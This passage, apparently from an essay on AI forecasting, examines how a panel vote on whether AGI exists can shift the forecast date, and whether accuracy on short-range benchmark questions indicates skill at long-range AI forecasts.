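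At least one blog post used the old wording after the correction. In December 2025, Wladawsky-Berger (2025) wrote that the average expert saw "only a 23% chance" of the rapid scenario.

### When the panel decides whether AGI exists

LEAP's AGI question also depends on a vote, but experts give a probability directly. The median expert's 80% is therefore a probability that a majority will agree before 2100 that AGI exists, which is not quite the probability of AGI itself.

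FRI's definition covers at least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation. Testing that would take thousands of comparisons, and somebody would still have to decide which tasks count. It was more practical for FRI to use a vote, because experts can weigh incomplete evidence.

The date can depend heavily on the voting rule. If the share of panellists who accept that AGI exists rises by five percentage points a year, a rule that requires 80% agreement would give a date six years later than one that requires 50%, even though the machines are the same. A change in membership could have a similar effect, and few of the 2026 panellists are likely to be voting in the 2090s. Panellists may also be judging their own forecasts, so someone who predicted 2035 has a motive to recognise AGI in that year. FRI could reduce these problems by deciding in advance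 who votes and choosing people who made no forecast.

### Do good short-range forecasters see further?

Organisers have little evidence for using accuracy on this year's benchmarks to decide whose forecasts for 2050 to trust. On average, the Good Judgment Project's forecasts looked no more than a few months ahead, and Metaculus was poorly calibrated on forecasts more than a year ahead.

In *Long-range subjective-probability forecasts of slow-motion variables in world politics*, Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues (2023) scored forecasts from 1988 and 1997 that looked up to 25 years ahead. Specialists beat generalists at predicting the spread of nuclear weapons, but not at predicting changes to national borders. Because this result compares people by their knowledge of a field, it doesn't show whether those who did best in the first year also did best in the twenty-fifth.

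Short-range questions can help judge long-range views only when those views imply different short-range results. Suppose people who expect HLMI by 2035 give some 2027 result an 80% chance, and people who expect HLMI after 2060 give the same result a 40% chance. If the result happens, the odds favouring the early group over the late group double. If both groups give it 70%, the result doesn't help choose between them. AI Digest's benchmark questions were closer to the second case, since respondents who expected HLMI by 2030 did about as well as those who expected it later.

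Two forecasters may agree on the trend until 2030 but disagree about whether it will continue afterwards. No result before 2030 will favour one forecast over the other unless they disagree about something earlier, such as whether a particular training method will stop improving. Organisers could ask forecasters who disagree to name such results in advance.

Following the same people over increasingly distant questions would be more direct. Carlini promised to email his respondents every January from 2026 to 2030 to show them how accurate their predictions were. If enough of them answered questions due in different years, he could test whether the people who did well in the first year were still ahead in the fifth.
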